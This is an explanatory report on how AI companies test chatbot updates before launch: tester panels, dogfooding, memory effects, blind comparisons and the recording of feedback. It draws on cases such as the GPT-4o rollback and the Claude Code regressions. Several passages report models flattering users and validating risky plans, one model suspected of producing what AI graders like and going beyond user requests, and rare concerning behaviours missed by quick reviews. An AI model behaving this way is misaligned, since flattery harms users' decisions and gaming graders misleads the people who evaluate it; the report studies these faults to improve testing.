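Test prompts usually include no user history, but a chatbot with memory may draw on months of a real user's earlier chats. To study the effect of this history, Jain and colleagues had 38 college students use a chatbot for two weeks, averaging 90 queries each. The researchers then asked five models for personal advice with and without the students' histories, and an LLM judge checked whether the advice was too agreeable.

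A memory profile, which condenses a user's history into a short description, raised agreement by 45% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 33% for Claude Sonnet 4 and 16% for GPT 4.1 Mini. For Llama 4 Scout, the full conversation history raised agreement instead, by 25%. GPT 5.1 showed no significant change in either case, so a company can apparently build a model that uses information about its user without agreeing with them more.

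The larger comparison by Bhattacharjee and colleagues supports this. Across 14 models, placing a matching user profile directly before the question raised inappropriate agreement by 6.97 percentage points. A previous conversation containing a different person's details also raised it, while a long stretch of impersonal analysis lowered it slightly. The increase therefore seems to come more from personal material than from the amount of text.

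Human testers in a launch review can miss these changes too. A tester who opens a fresh account for each candidate, or turns memory off to keep the comparison fair, removes the history a long-time user would bring. Kirgis and colleagues turned memory off for good methodological reasons and acknowledge that they couldn't test its influence.

### When a warmer tone costs accuracy

Complaints about tone, like those some testers made about the April 2025 update, may reflect more than taste, because there is evidence that tone and accuracy can change together. Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2025), in *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable*, trained models to sound warmer. Their instructions for making an answer warmer were to keep every factual detail and add things like empathy, reassurance and a relaxed style. The warmer models still became less reliable and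 more likely to validate users' false beliefs, particularly when users expressed emotion.

The stubborn-user experiment fits with this. Tang and colleagues found that a model's position weakened in 44.3% of the turns in which the simulated user appealed to emotion, compared with 20% of those that relied on faulty logic. The simulated user chose when to use each tactic, so some of this wide gap may reflect timing rather than the tactics themselves.

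A model can be pleasant without being dishonest. When Pulipaka and colleagues instructed eight models to put accuracy first, sycophancy fell sharply in all of them, from 64.4% to 7.4% for Gemini 3.8 Flash, but the models also became colder. Gemini 3.8 Flash ignored or mishandled the user's feelings in 5.5% of the relevant scenarios before the instruction and 41.8% after it. On a sycophancy test alone, this would have looked like a clear success. A longer instruction that asked for both honesty and proportionate warmth then cut sycophancy by roughly half or more in the four models they tried it on, with no increase in coldness. However, they had tuned that instruction against their own scoring rules, so it may work less well elsewhere.

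A neutral tone can also mislead testers. In one experiment, Cheng and colleagues varied whether the reply sounded warm and human or neutral and machine-like. The style made no significant difference to how far a sycophantic reply shifted people's judgment. A sycophantic reply in a dry, balanced voice can do the same harm as a gushing one, and people are much less likely to notice anything wrong with it.

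### Changes that interact

When a company combines changes that passed testing separately, as OpenAI did in the April 2025 update, those changes can interact. Ten changes can be tested separately in ten tests, but they form 1,013 possible combinations of two or more, including 45 pairs. In practice the company sensibly tests the final combination, but if it reuses the tests that each change already passed, it may miss the same problems again.

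Test results can also depend on the product around the model. Kirgis and colleagues tested API versions that OpenAI describes as the models used in ChatGPT, but GPT-4o behaved differently on the website. Its bad-behavior score was 12.70 through the API and 7.40 on the website, where it also referred users to help about 40 times as often. GPT-5's scores were 1.95 and 2.26, a difference well within the noise. Something about the website, perhaps its standing instructions or safety filters, apparently affected GPT-4o a lot and GPT-5 little. A company that tests a candidate through the API could therefore approve behavior that its users never see, or reject a model for a fault that the product would have suppressed.

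The same audit found that an API version could change while its name stayed the same. In August 2025, soon after its launch, GPT-5 showed about ten times as much bad behavior as good on Spiral-Bench, the benchmark from which the audit took its scenarios. When Kirgis and colleagues repeated the test in early October, the ratio was roughly reversed. Different teams ran the two tests, so a difference in procedure could have contributed. But GPT-4o's results were roughly the same both times, which makes a change in GPT-5 or its settings the likelier explanation. When a company changes a model or its settings, earlier test results and testers' impressions both go out of date.

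### Faults that nobody thought to test for

After the rollback, OpenAI wrote that people had started using ChatGPT for deeply personal advice, which had been less common a year earlier and hadn't been a primary focus for the company. Its tests were therefore designed for a somewhat different set of users from the people actually using ChatGPT.

Mythos Preview is a cleaner example. Before its release, Anthropic added prompts about illegal and controlled substances to its standard test of harmful requests. The model responded inappropriately to more than 25% of the new prompts, compared with less than 5% for Opus 4.6. These responses accounted for almost all of its lower overall score. A second, supposedly more difficult test didn't include those prompts, and Mythos Preview scored 99.14% on it, compared with 99.19% for Opus 4.6. Without the new prompts, Mythos Preview would have looked about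 as safe as its predecessor.

Even a test for the right fault can miss it if the fault is defined too narrowly. In the stereotype conversations, Tang and colleagues counted a collapse only if the model stated the stereotype as a general truth. One model instead advised a traveler to act as if everyone in a country were a thief, adding that the traveler didn't have to believe it. This didn't count as a collapse, but the researchers had foreseen such answers and recorded them separately. A company that kept only the main count would have recorded this answer as a success.

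A human tester can notice that an answer is odd without deciding in advance what kind of fault to look for, and can follow up immediately. The company still needs a behavioral evaluation, a repeatable test of how the model acts, to learn how common the fault is.

### Does extended use do better?

Most of the evidence above supports testing with long conversations, which isn't quite the same as long use by human testers. Software ran the conversations in *SPINE* and *FIGS*, and a language model played the user in the ChatGPT audit. None of these studies compares testers who spent an hour with a model to testers who spent a week. Extended hands-on use plausibly catches problems that tests miss, and the testers who doubted the April 2025 update are a good example, but none of the sources cited here measures how often this happens.

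How testers spend their time probably matters more than how much time they have. Someone who starts 40 new chats in an afternoon mostly sees first replies. To find a model that gives in, a tester has to stay in one conversation and disagree with it, preferably while being wrong. A polite tester with sensible opinions may never give the model a bad idea to flatter. Long use is better at revealing repeated faults, such as stock praise or attempts to prolong the conversation, because these appear whatever the subject is.

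People also differ over what counts as sycophancy. Two research assistants graded each conversation for Kirgis and colleagues. They agreed well on whether a reply referred the user to help, with a kappa of 0.73 (0 means no more agreement than chance would produce, and 1 means perfect agreement). For sycophancy, kappa was about 0.20, and each assistant agreed more closely with GPT-5's grades than with the other assistant's. The assistants were undergraduates working with overlapping categories, and the researchers think more training would have helped. Expert testers might do better. Still, if two people disagree this often about the same replies, one tester's failure to notice flattery isn't strong evidence that there was none.

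Testers can also enjoy the flattery. Participants in the *Science* study often called the sycophantic models "objective" or "fair", and controlling for their familiarity with AI didn't remove the effects. Using invented problems may not protect testers either, since people's sense of being right shifted more in imagined dilemmas than in live chats about real ones. A research assistant in the ChatGPT audit, whose job was to look for bad behavior, called GPT-4o's sycophancy "very well done" and thought the conversation didn't seem dangerous.

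Growing used to a tone is harder to document, but the assistants' notes show how much a comparison can affect a judgment. Several praised GPT-5 after grading GPT-4o, and one called it "so much better" at replying objectively. GPT-5 was better, but on the website it still averaged nearly one instance of sycophancy per turn. A baseline model that flatters users can distort a tester's judgment in the same way, as the previous version of GPT-4o may have done in the April 2025 review. Testers may also stop noticing after a few days what seemed excessive at first, so first impressions may be worth writing down, even from testers who will use the model for weeks.

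Some harms take longer to appear than any launch review lasts. A person may gradually stop asking friends for advice because the chatbot is easier to talk to, without any single conversation looking wrong. The two-week study by Jain and colleagues measured changes in the models' answers, not in the students' lives. A tester with one week has even less chance of seeing dependence develop, and is using the model because it's their job.

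Most testers are also the wrong people to show what happens to someone in a manic episode. They can play the part, as Kimi K2 did, but someone pretending to believe that elevators obey their thoughts can stop at any time and won't be awake at four in the morning asking the model what to do next.

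## Choosing testers: what employees and invited outsiders can and cannot notice

To test a candidate model, a company can ask its model-behavior specialists, other employees, trusted outside testers, users who opt in to a preview, or experts in a field such as medicine. None of these groups closely resembles the public that will use the model. The groups also differ from one another in their work, their knowledge of AI and their reasons for wanting the launch to go well, so they tend to miss different faults.

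| Group | Likely to notice | Likely to miss | Incentives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model-behavior specialists | Changes in tone; departures from the company's rules for its models | Faults in kinds of work they don't do; bad habits that the baseline already had | Finding faults is their job, but they may have helped design the candidate |
| Employees at large | Errors, delays and bugs in their own, often technical, work | Trouble that beginners, teenagers or lonely people would have | They want a tool that works, but colleagues built it and many own shares |
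| Trusted testers | How the model compares with rival products | Slow changes, if their access is short; differences between the preview and the released product | Early access, and sometimes a fee or publicity |
| Opt-in users | Problems with real files, long projects and unusual habits | What happens to people who never change a setting | They want the product to suit them and can leave if it doesn't |
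| Domain experts, such as clinicians | Answers that sound sensible but are dangerous in their field | Most things outside that field | A professional reputation, and often a fee |

The table mostly reflects what one would expect from people's jobs and habits. There doesn't seem to be a published study that compares what several of these groups find when they try the same faulty model.

Specialists are the obvious people to ask about tone, and OpenAI's Model Behavior team was uneasy about the April 2025 update. But specialists may also have helped design the model they are testing, and someone who has spent months making a model warmer may be slow to see warmth as a fault. At least some of the specialists should therefore have had no part in the model's design.

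Clinicians can recognize risks that other testers would take for ordinary conversation. If a user writes that they now need only three hours of sleep and have started four companies this week, a psychiatrist would suspect mania, but an engineer may think the user is just enthusiastic. The company still has to ask its experts the right question. A clinical psychiatrist who assessed Mythos Preview for Anthropic found it the least defensive of the models compared when prompts were emotionally charged. That assessment was part of Anthropic's work on the model's own welfare, and a psychiatrist studying how the same conversations would affect a patient would look for different things.

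### What people use chatbots for

Most of what people ask ChatGPT has little to do with the work of an AI company. *How People Use ChatGPT* (Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues, 2025) used software to classify a representative sample of conversations. By mid-2025, more than 70% of messages were unrelated to work, up from 53% about a year before. Practical guidance, information seeking and writing together made up nearly 80% of conversations.

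Programming accounted for just 4.2% of messages in June 2025, according to a Harvard summary of the study. That figure leaves out separate coding tools, so it understates how much programmers rely on AI. Still, a software engineer who tests a chatbot by coding with it is testing a use that accounts for fewer than one in 20 messages. About one in ten messages involve tutoring, according to *What over 2.5 Billion Daily Messages Reveal About ChatGPT Use*, a United Nations University digest of the same research, but few AI company employees have schoolwork they need help with.

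Chatterji and colleagues found that self-expression, like programming, was a relatively small share of ChatGPT use. But people were sending ChatGPT about 2.5 billion messages a day by mid-2025, so even 1% of use would be 25 million messages a day. A company can therefore have a very large number of customers who use its product for self-expression, even if very few of its testers do.

More recent surveys cover only work, but they show how unusual heavy users are. Lazer, Uslu and colleagues (2026), in *AI and Time at Work*, surveyed 38,375 American adults in the summer of 2026 and found that 55% of workers did not use AI for their jobs even once a month. Another 9% said AI saved them eight or more hours a week, and they accounted for more than half of all the hours saved. Bick, Blandin and colleagues (2026), in *What Work Does Generative AI Do?*, call adoption "widespread but shallow" because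 people in many occupations use AI for many tasks, but for most of those tasks, fewer than half of workers use it. An AI company's employees probably have most in common with the 9%, so an update that suits them could still confuse someone who opens the app twice a month and has forgotten how it worked.

### The biases of dogfooding

Employees have some advantages as testers because they can use a candidate model for weeks, do actual work with it, and complain directly to the people who made it. Their experience still differs from a customer's, beginning with what they use the model for.

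Anthropic gave staff an early version of Mythos Preview on February 24, 2026, six weeks before it published the system card. Some of them talked to the model about personal matters and compared its advice to a trusted friend's. But Anthropic acknowledges that comparatively few people with access would have emotional or personal conversations with the model, because it was offered mainly for technical work. This does little harm while only partner organizations have the model. However, Anthropic plans to use its findings when it releases later models, and it will have learned less about such conversations than about code.

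Staff also know how to get good results. Engineers at Anthropic who handed Mythos Preview a long task and came back later were often impressed, while some who worked with it step by step found it too slow and got less out of it. An employee who learns that a model does badly in one mode will switch to the other, which a customer may not know exists, and an employee who gets a poor answer to a vague request will rewrite the request. These workarounds are sensible, but they make it less likely that anyone reports the problem.

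Employees and outsiders also have different expectations of AI. For *The AI expectations gap*, Sacher, Cotter and colleagues (2026) asked Anthropic's staff and American adults mostly the same questions. Of the staff, 59% said a task well suited to AI took them a quarter of the usual time or less, compared with 26% of the adults who used AI at work. More than half of the staff, but only 5% of US workers, thought that by 2030 AI could handle at least 80% of the work they do now. The staff's jobs may suit AI better, so these results don't show how much of the gap comes from skill or enthusiasm.

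*2030년까지 AI의 발전 기대에 대한 차이 연구* (2026), a Korean-language summary, reports that the survey covered 1,334 employees and 10,980 other adults in August 2026. The two groups largely agreed about what AI could already do, which counts against the idea that employees are just overly impressed by their own product. It is also hard to say which way high expectations would bias a vibe check, since one employee may judge a merely good model harshly while another may excuse a bad answer because they expect the next version to fix it.

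Employees also have a stake in the launch. They may own shares, have friends on the team or want the project to be over. Some speak up anyway, as when Google employees were scathing about the company's Bard chatbot before its release in 2023. But an employee risks more by complaining than a customer does, particularly in the last week before a launch.

Finally, employees may be using a different product from everyone else. Software companies give staff experimental versions so that they can test new features early, but a bug in the public version may not appear in the experimental one.

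### Claude Code in March and April 2026

Claude Code is Anthropic's programming tool, in which Claude reads and edits files and runs commands on a user's computer. In March and April 2026, many users complained that it had become worse. In *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, Anthropic explained that it had eventually traced the complaints to changes in the software around the model, and that the underlying models had not changed.

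| Change | In effect | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Default reasoning effort lowered from high to medium | March 4 to April 7 | Users found Claude Code less intelligent |
| Old reasoning cleared from sessions idle for over an hour | March 26 to April 10 | A bug repeated the clearing on every turn, and Claude seemed forgetful and repetitive |
| Instruction to write less | April 16 to April 20 | Coding quality fell |

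Before the first change, Anthropic's tests showed that medium effort made Claude slightly less intelligent but much faster on most tasks. Anthropic expected users to like this trade-off, but many didn't. It then added notices and an easier way to choose the effort level, but most users stayed on medium. The problem was mainly that Anthropic misjudged what customers wanted. The episode also shows why testers should try the default settings, because an expert who immediately turns the effort up never uses the product as most people do.

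The second change caused a fault that staff might have been expected to notice. Claude's reasoning, which it writes out before acting, normally stays in the conversation so that Claude can later see why it did something. Anthropic meant to clear old reasoning once, when a user returned to an idle session. Instead, a bug cleared it again on every turn, so Claude kept working with less and less record of its reasons. Human and automated code reviews, several kinds of automated tests, and staff's own use of the product (dogfooding) all missed the bug. Anthropic took more than a week to find and confirm the cause.

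Anthropic was running an unrelated experiment only on internal users, which made the bug harder to reproduce. A separate change to how Claude Code displayed its reasoning suppressed the bug in most command-line sessions, so Anthropic missed it even when testing external builds.

Anthropic called idle sessions a corner case. The developer Simon Willison (2026) wrote in a blog post that he had 11 of them open as he wrote, and estimated that he spent more time prompting in old sessions than in new ones. Willison is a prolific developer and hardly typical, but Claude Code is meant for customers like him. A test plan based on how such customers work would have included a session left overnight.

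The third change had the most testing. Before releasing Opus 4.7, Anthropic added an instruction to keep text between actions to 25 words and final responses to 100 words unless the task needed more. It shipped the instruction after "multiple weeks of internal testing" showed no drop in the evaluations it ran. When complaints continued, Anthropic ran a broader set of evaluations and removed lines from the instructions to see what each one did. One evaluation showed a 3% drop for both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7, and Anthropic withdrew the length instruction.

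Unsurprisingly, employees missed a drop of this size. If Claude's success rate fell from 80% to 77%, someone who gave it 100 tasks would see about three extra failures, which could easily be bad luck. Anthropic would need to run roughly 3,000 tasks on each version to detect the difference reliably. A wider set of evaluations helped, but more weeks of staff use probably would not have helped much.

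Anthropic began investigating complaints in early March, when only the first change could have caused them. It says the reports were hard to distinguish from the usual variation in feedback, and that neither internal use nor evaluations reproduced the problems at first. Later, the changes affected different users at different times, which made the complaints look inconsistent.

Some customers had better evidence than Anthropic's testers. InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints* describes an audit by one user, Stella Laurenzo, who analyzed 6,852 session files containing 234,760 actions. She found that Claude had shifted from researching a problem first toward editing straight away. Anthropic's account doesn't confirm all her claims, but the symptoms she reported match the causes Anthropic found. Anthropic said that users made the fixes possible by sending feedback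 or posting specific, reproducible examples.

Anthropic promised that a larger share of its staff would use the exact public build of Claude Code, but didn't say how large. It also promised broader evaluations for every change to the tool's standing instructions, and more gradual rollouts for changes that might make Claude less intelligent.

The promise about builds is good but would not have fixed everything. InfoQ lists different internal builds among the reasons Anthropic missed all three problems. Anthropic's account supports this explanation best for the idle-session bug, but the display change hid even that bug from people testing external builds. The whole staff also can't move to the public build, because somebody has to try new features before customers get them. A company could have some employees use each build and record which build each complaint came from.

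### Trusted testers and the GPT-5 launch

Trusted testers don't work for the company, but the company chooses them. Google's search for "power users" of Gemini would bring in people who know rival chatbots well and notice small differences. Even if they come from many professions, they will mostly be enthusiasts. OpenAI's outside subject-matter experts know particular fields more deeply, but they mostly assess what a model can do.

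OpenAI also invites people who will talk about a model in public. Willison (2025) describes being one of five developers whom OpenAI brought to its headquarters for a preview about two weeks before it released GPT-5 on August 7, 2025. They signed nondisclosure agreements and video releases, then were paid to spend a couple of hours with the new models while a professional crew filmed them for a video that OpenAI put on YouTube. This was at least partly marketing, and OpenAI may well have had other testers who worked quietly for longer. But the five were among the first outsiders to give their opinion of GPT-5 publicly.

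Some early opinions of GPT-5 were very good. Bloomberg's *OpenAI’s GPT-5 Met With Mixed Reviews, Confusion in First Day* (2025) quotes Willison calling it "my new favorite model", but also notes that people with early access had caveats. The public was less impressed. Axios' *OpenAI's big GPT-5 launch gets bumpy* (2025) reports that users posted examples of the model making simple mistakes in math and geography, despite its strong benchmark scores and praise from early testers.

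Part of the explanation is that many users were getting something worse than the testers had. GPT-5 combined models that answered quickly with models that reasoned for longer, and software chose between them. That software broke for part of a day after the launch, and Altman said GPT-5 had "seemed way dumber" as a result. Even when the software worked, quality varied a lot. Two days after the launch, Willison posted a comment from Ethan Mollick, a professor who writes about AI. Mollick pointed out that GPT-5 ranked first on one independent index at its highest reasoning setting, but below GPT-4.1, an older OpenAI model, at its lowest.

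The blog post *Don't learn the wrong lesson* describes a video in which Theo Browne, another of the five developers, half apologized for his praise, saying that the public had received a different GPT-5 from the one he tested. The post accepts that he was sincere but argues that taking part in the launch had probably amplified his excitement, whatever he thought himself. Both explanations are plausible, and no public evidence favors one over the other. The post advises against confident verdicts in the first few days with a model, which is hard advice to follow for testers who get only a two-hour preview.

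The testers were also developers, and Axios thought GPT-5 was at its best in coding. So they may have described their own experience accurately but predicted other users' experience poorly.

The angriest complaints about the GPT-5 launch were that OpenAI had removed GPT-4o and other older models without warning, which testers could not have learned from using GPT-5. Fortune (2025) reported that users mourned models that had served as therapists, friends and romantic partners. Platformer's *Three big lessons from the GPT-5 backlash* quotes a Reddit post with 10,000 upvotes, in which a user said GPT-4o had helped them through anxiety and depression. Altman agreed within days to bring GPT-4o back and called its sudden removal a mistake. A few testers who talked to GPT-4o every evening could have warned OpenAI about this reaction if the company had told them what it planned to remove, though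 their attachment wouldn't have made GPT-4o a good model to keep.

### High scores and poor impressions in November 2026

Benchmark scores and users' impressions still differ. *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reviewed OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra after its release in November 2026. Astra scored at or near the top of many benchmarks, but Mowshowitz, who writes roundups of reactions to new models, found most of the feedback negative. People described a model that could solve extremely hard problems and then misunderstand what the user wanted.

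One of the conflicting scores was supposed to measure alignment, roughly whether a model acts as people intend. Astra scored 37.6% on the alignment part of a benchmark called GDPx, four times the previous best. Much of the gain came from healthcare and insurance tasks, where it asked permission before acting and didn't leak personal data. Mowshowitz still thought Astra seemed "pretty misaligned", partly because it tended to go beyond what users asked for. He suspects it is very good at producing what an AI grader will like. If he is right, its scores could be high for some of the same reasons that people dislike working with it.

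His roundup probably overrepresents complaints, because the people who post about a new model within days are mostly heavy users, and annoyed people post more. But Altman wrote in his launch announcement that OpenAI had more work to do on making its models "nice to work with". That suggests somebody inside the company had noticed the problem before the public did, and OpenAI released Astra anyway.

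### How many employees would see a rare problem

A large staff is likely to run into a rare fault if employees encounter it as often as other users do. Suppose a fault affects 0.15% of users and 2,000 employees try the candidate model. Under that condition, the company can expect 3 cases, and the chance of seeing none is 0.9985^2000, or about 5%.

If employees are only a tenth as prone to the problem, the company can expect 0.3 cases, and the chance of seeing none rises to about 74%. After launch, the same fault would affect about a million people in a product with 700 million weekly users, the number Platformer gives for ChatGPT in August 2025.

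Employees could easily differ this much from the public. The fault might appear only in long conversations about a personal crisis. If 3% of users have such conversations and one in 20 of those people runs into the fault, it again affects 0.15% of all users. Among 2,000 ordinary users, about 60 would have such conversations. If only 6 employees do, the chance that none of them runs into the fault is 0.95⁶, or about 74%.

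The company could get that chance back down to 5% by finding 20,000 employees with the same habits, or by recruiting 60 people who already use the model for this kind of conversation.

These calculations are too optimistic because they assume that everyone who encounters the fault recognizes and reports it. If only one in three does, a company whose employees are as likely as the public to encounter the fault has a 37% chance of receiving no reports. If employees are a tenth as likely to encounter it, the chance is about 90%. The calculations also assume that employees encounter faults independently. If an internal experiment hides a bug from everyone in the office, adding more employees there won't reveal it.

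### Composing a panel

A company can start from what people will do with the model and who could get hurt, then look for testers who fit. Starting from who is available tends to produce a panel of engineers. For a general chatbot with room for 100 testers, a reasonable first attempt might be:

- 10 model-behavior specialists, half of whom had no part in designing the candidate
- 25 employees from across the company, using the exact public build with its default settings
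- 40 outsiders with ordinary uses, including students, older people and people who rarely use AI
- 15 heavy users of the current model, some of them attached to it and some with projects that run for days
- 10 domain experts, such as clinicians and teachers

These numbers are guesses, and a coding tool would need a different mix. The panel includes 40 ordinary users because they are likely to run into common problems that specialists have learned to avoid. If a fault affects one in 20 ordinary users, there is about a 13% chance that none of the 40 encounters it. If a fault affects 0.15% of users, there is about an 86% chance that nobody on the whole panel encounters it, assuming its members are typical users. The company therefore needs to recruit testers who are likely to encounter the rare problems it can foresee, and roll the model out gradually to catch some of the others.

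Recruiting testers for a specific risk has limits, since a company shouldn't give an untested chatbot to people in a mental health crisis. Clinicians can play the part of a patient, and they can read long conversations from earlier models when users have agreed to it. Neither is quite the same as observing someone in crisis use the new model, but a psychiatrist who has treated many manic patients will probably imitate one better than an engineer would.

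Testers have less reason to please the company if they receive a flat fee whatever they conclude, and it is better to leave out anyone who will appear in launch publicity. Testers should use the same settings, memory and standing instructions that customers will get, and some of them should try the product again if it changes after they finish. The company should also tell them what it will remove at launch, since people who used GPT-4o every night could not object to a plan to remove it that they hadn't heard about.

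Replacing about a third of the panel for each launch would keep some testers who know the baseline well and add others who aren't yet used to its style.

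## Running a vibe check and recording what testers say

Even a carefully chosen panel can produce notes that nobody can use. If a tester writes only "It feels off", the reviewer doesn't know which version she tried, what she asked it or whether the same thing would happen again. A company can prevent most of these gaps by planning the sessions and saving the details while testers work.

### Setting up the sessions

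Testers should compare the candidate with the baseline side by side, because few people remember exactly how last month's answers read. They shouldn't know which model is which, since a tester who knows that engineers made the candidate warmer may read warmth into its answers. The software should also randomize the positions of the two answers, because testers may favor one position. Itzhak and colleagues had LLM judges compare each pair of answers twice, with the order reversed the second time, in case the judges had this bias.

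Testers can sometimes recognize a model even when its name is hidden. According to Anthropic, Mythos Preview often used the expressions "wedge" and "belt and suspenders" as well as Commonwealth spellings, which could give it away to anyone who had used it for a week. The company running the vibe check can ask testers at the end which model they think is new. If almost everyone guesses correctly, the comparison wasn't really blind.

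Two models can share a fault, as the last two versions of GPT-4o did in April 2025, and a tester who only picks the better answer can miss it. So the tester should also say whether each answer would be acceptable by itself.

Testers should spend most of their time on their own tasks, because the wording of a prompt can change which model looks better. In an experiment by Itzhak and colleagues, a language model rewrote programming exercises the way a beginner might ask them, and LLM judges chose between answers from the beginner's point of view. The judges preferred GPT-5.1 to a smaller OpenAI model, GPT-OSS-20B, 3% of the time with the original wording, 6% with a neutral rewording, and 77% with the beginner's wording. The size of the shift is uncertain, because people and LLM judges agreed poorly on the rewritten prompts in a small check. Still, a company that gives every tester the same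 tidy prompts may rank two models in the wrong order for many of its users.

Giving testers a few shared prompts also helps the reviewer compare their reactions. If eight testers dislike eight different answers, the reviewer can't easily tell whether they found one fault or eight. But if seven dislike the same answer and one loves it, the reviewer learns something about the answer and about that tester.

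Long conversations need a different arrangement, because two conversations that start with the same message diverge after the first reply. The tester can hold one with each model, in random order, and compare them afterward. Memory should be on for some of these, but then the tester needs a separate copy of their account for each model, so that neither model can draw on what the tester told the other.

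A model can answer the same prompt differently each time, so testers should rerun any prompt whose reply bothers them. If a fault appears in 30% of replies, a tester has a 70% chance of missing it in one run and about a 17% chance of missing it in five.

All this takes time. For a small part of their study, Itzhak and colleagues had six graduate students each compare 12 pairs of coding answers on seven qualities. This took about an hour, even though the researchers had picked easier pairs. At that pace, a two-hour preview like the one OpenAI gave five developers before GPT-5 leaves time for about 24 comparisons and no long conversations.

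A vibe check squeezed into one afternoon would have the same problems as the safety review Anthropic ran before letting employees use Mythos Preview in coding tools. Anthropic held the model back for 24 hours while specialists ran roughly a dozen quick assessments. It later found that these assessments had missed the most concerning behaviors, which emerged only once employees were using the model more widely. Many of the worst behaviors were rare, and a small group couldn't supply the variety of normal use. The deadline also encouraged people to look for the most blatant failures.

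Instructions also affect what testers find. If the company asks testers how they like the new tone, they will write about tone and may not mention that a pleasant answer was wrong. An open question, such as "What, if anything, bothered you?", is a better start. A question about consequences, such as "Would you want a friend to act on this answer?", can then move testers past style. Testers need to know what engineers changed, or they might never try a new memory feature, but the company can tell them halfway through, after they have written down a first impression.

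Each tester should submit a judgment before talking to other testers or seeing any scores. If four out of ten testers separately write that the candidate flatters them, the reviewer has four observations, but may have little more than one if a respected tester posts "so sycophantic!!" in a shared channel and three colleagues agree. Testers with small doubts may also keep quiet after a senior colleague announces that this is the best model yet. Similarly, a tester who has just seen the candidate win its A/B test may attribute her doubts to a bad mood.

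Discussion is still useful afterward, because one tester may be able to describe something that another noticed but couldn't put into words. The company should keep the original notes and record later opinions separately.

### What to write down

Software can automatically save the full transcript, the exact build and the settings. On April 8, 2026, the day after publishing its Mythos Preview system card, Anthropic removed a quote from it that had actually come from Opus 4.6. That mistake was harmless, but a similar one in a launch review could lead reviewers to attribute a fault to the wrong model.

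The tester has to supply the rest. At the invented company, the tester who asked about lending her savings to her brother-in-law's restaurant wrote only that she somehow trusted the candidate less, which amounts to "It feels off." The next morning she tried a longer conversation.

The candidate calls the loan "a beautiful act of loyalty" and produces a correct repayment schedule. When she mentions that the restaurant has missed its rent twice, the candidate moves the first payment back six months and tells her that her patience will mean a lot to him. She adds that her husband is against the loan, and it offers to draft a message to help him see her side. It never asks whether she can afford to lose the money. The baseline, given the same information, suggests she look at the restaurant's accounts before lending anything.

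She can now write a proper record:

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Transcript | Both conversations in full, with the replies about the rent and the husband marked |
| Build and settings | Candidate build 14 and the current public baseline; default settings, memory on |
| What seemed wrong | "It's very nicely helping me do something stupid. The old one made me stop and think." |
| How often | In ten new runs of the opening request on each model, the candidate mentioned a risk twice and the baseline eight times |
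| Severity | High for anyone affected, who could lose most of their savings |
| Confidence | 80% that the candidate questions risky loans less often than the baseline; 50% that it does the same with other risky plans |
| Who might be harmed | People making a big decision with nobody else to ask |
| What would change her mind | The candidate mentions risks as often as the baseline on 20 risky plans that someone else wrote |

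On the first day, the tester mostly noticed the candidate model's praise. The record shows a different fault, a question missing from the model's replies. Engineers could remove every compliment without fixing that.

She didn't count the conversation that first bothered her, because she had picked it for its fault. If both models were equally likely to mention a risk, a gap of two against eight or wider would occur only about 2% of the time. But all 20 runs used the same request, so the difference could be specific to family loans, and she is less confident about other plans.

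Frequency and severity need separate fields because an annoying habit in every reply and a dangerous answer in one in 1,000 conversations require different responses. If testers give their confidence as a number, the company can later check how often a tester who says 80% is right. Asking what would change the tester's mind may help the reviewer most, because the answer describes a test that someone else can run.

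This form is long, and if filling it in takes 20 minutes, a busy tester will report only the problems she can already explain. She will leave out the vague ones, which are a large part of the reason for having a vibe check. Testers should be able to send a single line with one click and fill in the rest later if they or the reviewer want to pursue it. "I don't know" should be an acceptable answer to any question on the form.

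### Sorting vague comments

A panel of 100 can produce several hundred comments, and someone has to work out which ones describe the same thing. Itzhak and colleagues offer a vocabulary for grouping them. They collected 40 public comparisons of models from YouTube, Reddit, blogs and news articles and used language models to extract the informal tests in them. They then checked the results by hand and grouped what they found into input and output dimensions.

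The seven input dimensions describe what the tester asked:

- the type of task
- its complexity
- how much real-world context the prompt gives
- the role or audience it specifies
- how much it leaves unsaid
- how strict its constraints are
- whether it includes reference material, such as code or a document

The eleven output dimensions mostly describe how the tester judged the answer. Ten of them are correctness, clarity, cognitive load (how tiring the answer is to follow), style or tone, fit with the tester's work, friction (the model resists what the user wants), anthropomorphism (how human the model seems), handling of ambiguity, reliability across runs, and trustworthiness. The eleventh, the comparison setup, is part of the method.

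Labeling a comment makes it easier to see what to ask next. The comments in this table are typical phrases that Itzhak and colleagues list for these dimensions, with possible follow-up questions added.

| Comment | Dimension | Follow-up question |
|---|---|---|
| "Too much at once" | Cognitive load | Would a shorter answer fix it, or is the order confusing? |
| "Sounds like marketing" | Style or tone | Are the claims inflated too, or only the wording? |
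| "It kept insisting" | Friction | Was the model right to insist? |
| "Sometimes it works" | Reliability | How many times out of ten? |
| "Made bad assumptions" | Ambiguity handling | What did the prompt leave out? |

The input dimensions help when testers disagree. Suppose one tester finds the candidate's wedding toasts generic and another finds them excellent, but the first asked for "a toast for my sister" while the second pasted in a draft and asked for 100 words. They may have the same taste but have tested different kinds of prompt. A tally of the input dimensions can also show gaps in the testing, such as nobody on the panel having tried a long or deliberately vague prompt.

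Itzhak and colleagues told the language model labeling their examples to cite an exact phrase for each dimension and to mark missing information as not stated or uncertain. A person sorting testers' comments should follow the same rule. "It feels off" doesn't support any label, so the sorter should ask the tester what felt off instead of guessing that it was the tone.

None of the scheme's 18 dimensions covers telling users what they want to hear, which is a serious gap for a launch review. The complaint that HH, the April 2025 version of GPT-4o, validated users in over-the-top language would probably be filed under style. The gap is understandable, since the list comes largely from people deciding which model suits them. A company has to think about everyone else too, and should add a dimension for whether an answer serves the user's interests even when the user won't like it.

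### The "Impressions" section of the Mythos Preview card

System cards mostly report test results, but Anthropic tried adding a 20-page section called "Impressions" to its April 2026 card for Mythos Preview. The public normally learns a model's character by talking to it and sharing what it does, but only partner organizations had access to this model. Employees in various roles instead supplied observations and outputs they had found striking, revealing or amusing.

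Anthropic gave Mythos Preview access to Slack discussions about itself and asked it to describe its own patterns. Separate instances gave consistent answers, describing a model that was opinionated and less likely than its predecessors to give in when people disagreed with it. Users had often called it the least sycophantic model they had worked with, though it was sometimes overconfident. It also wrote densely and assumed readers shared its context.

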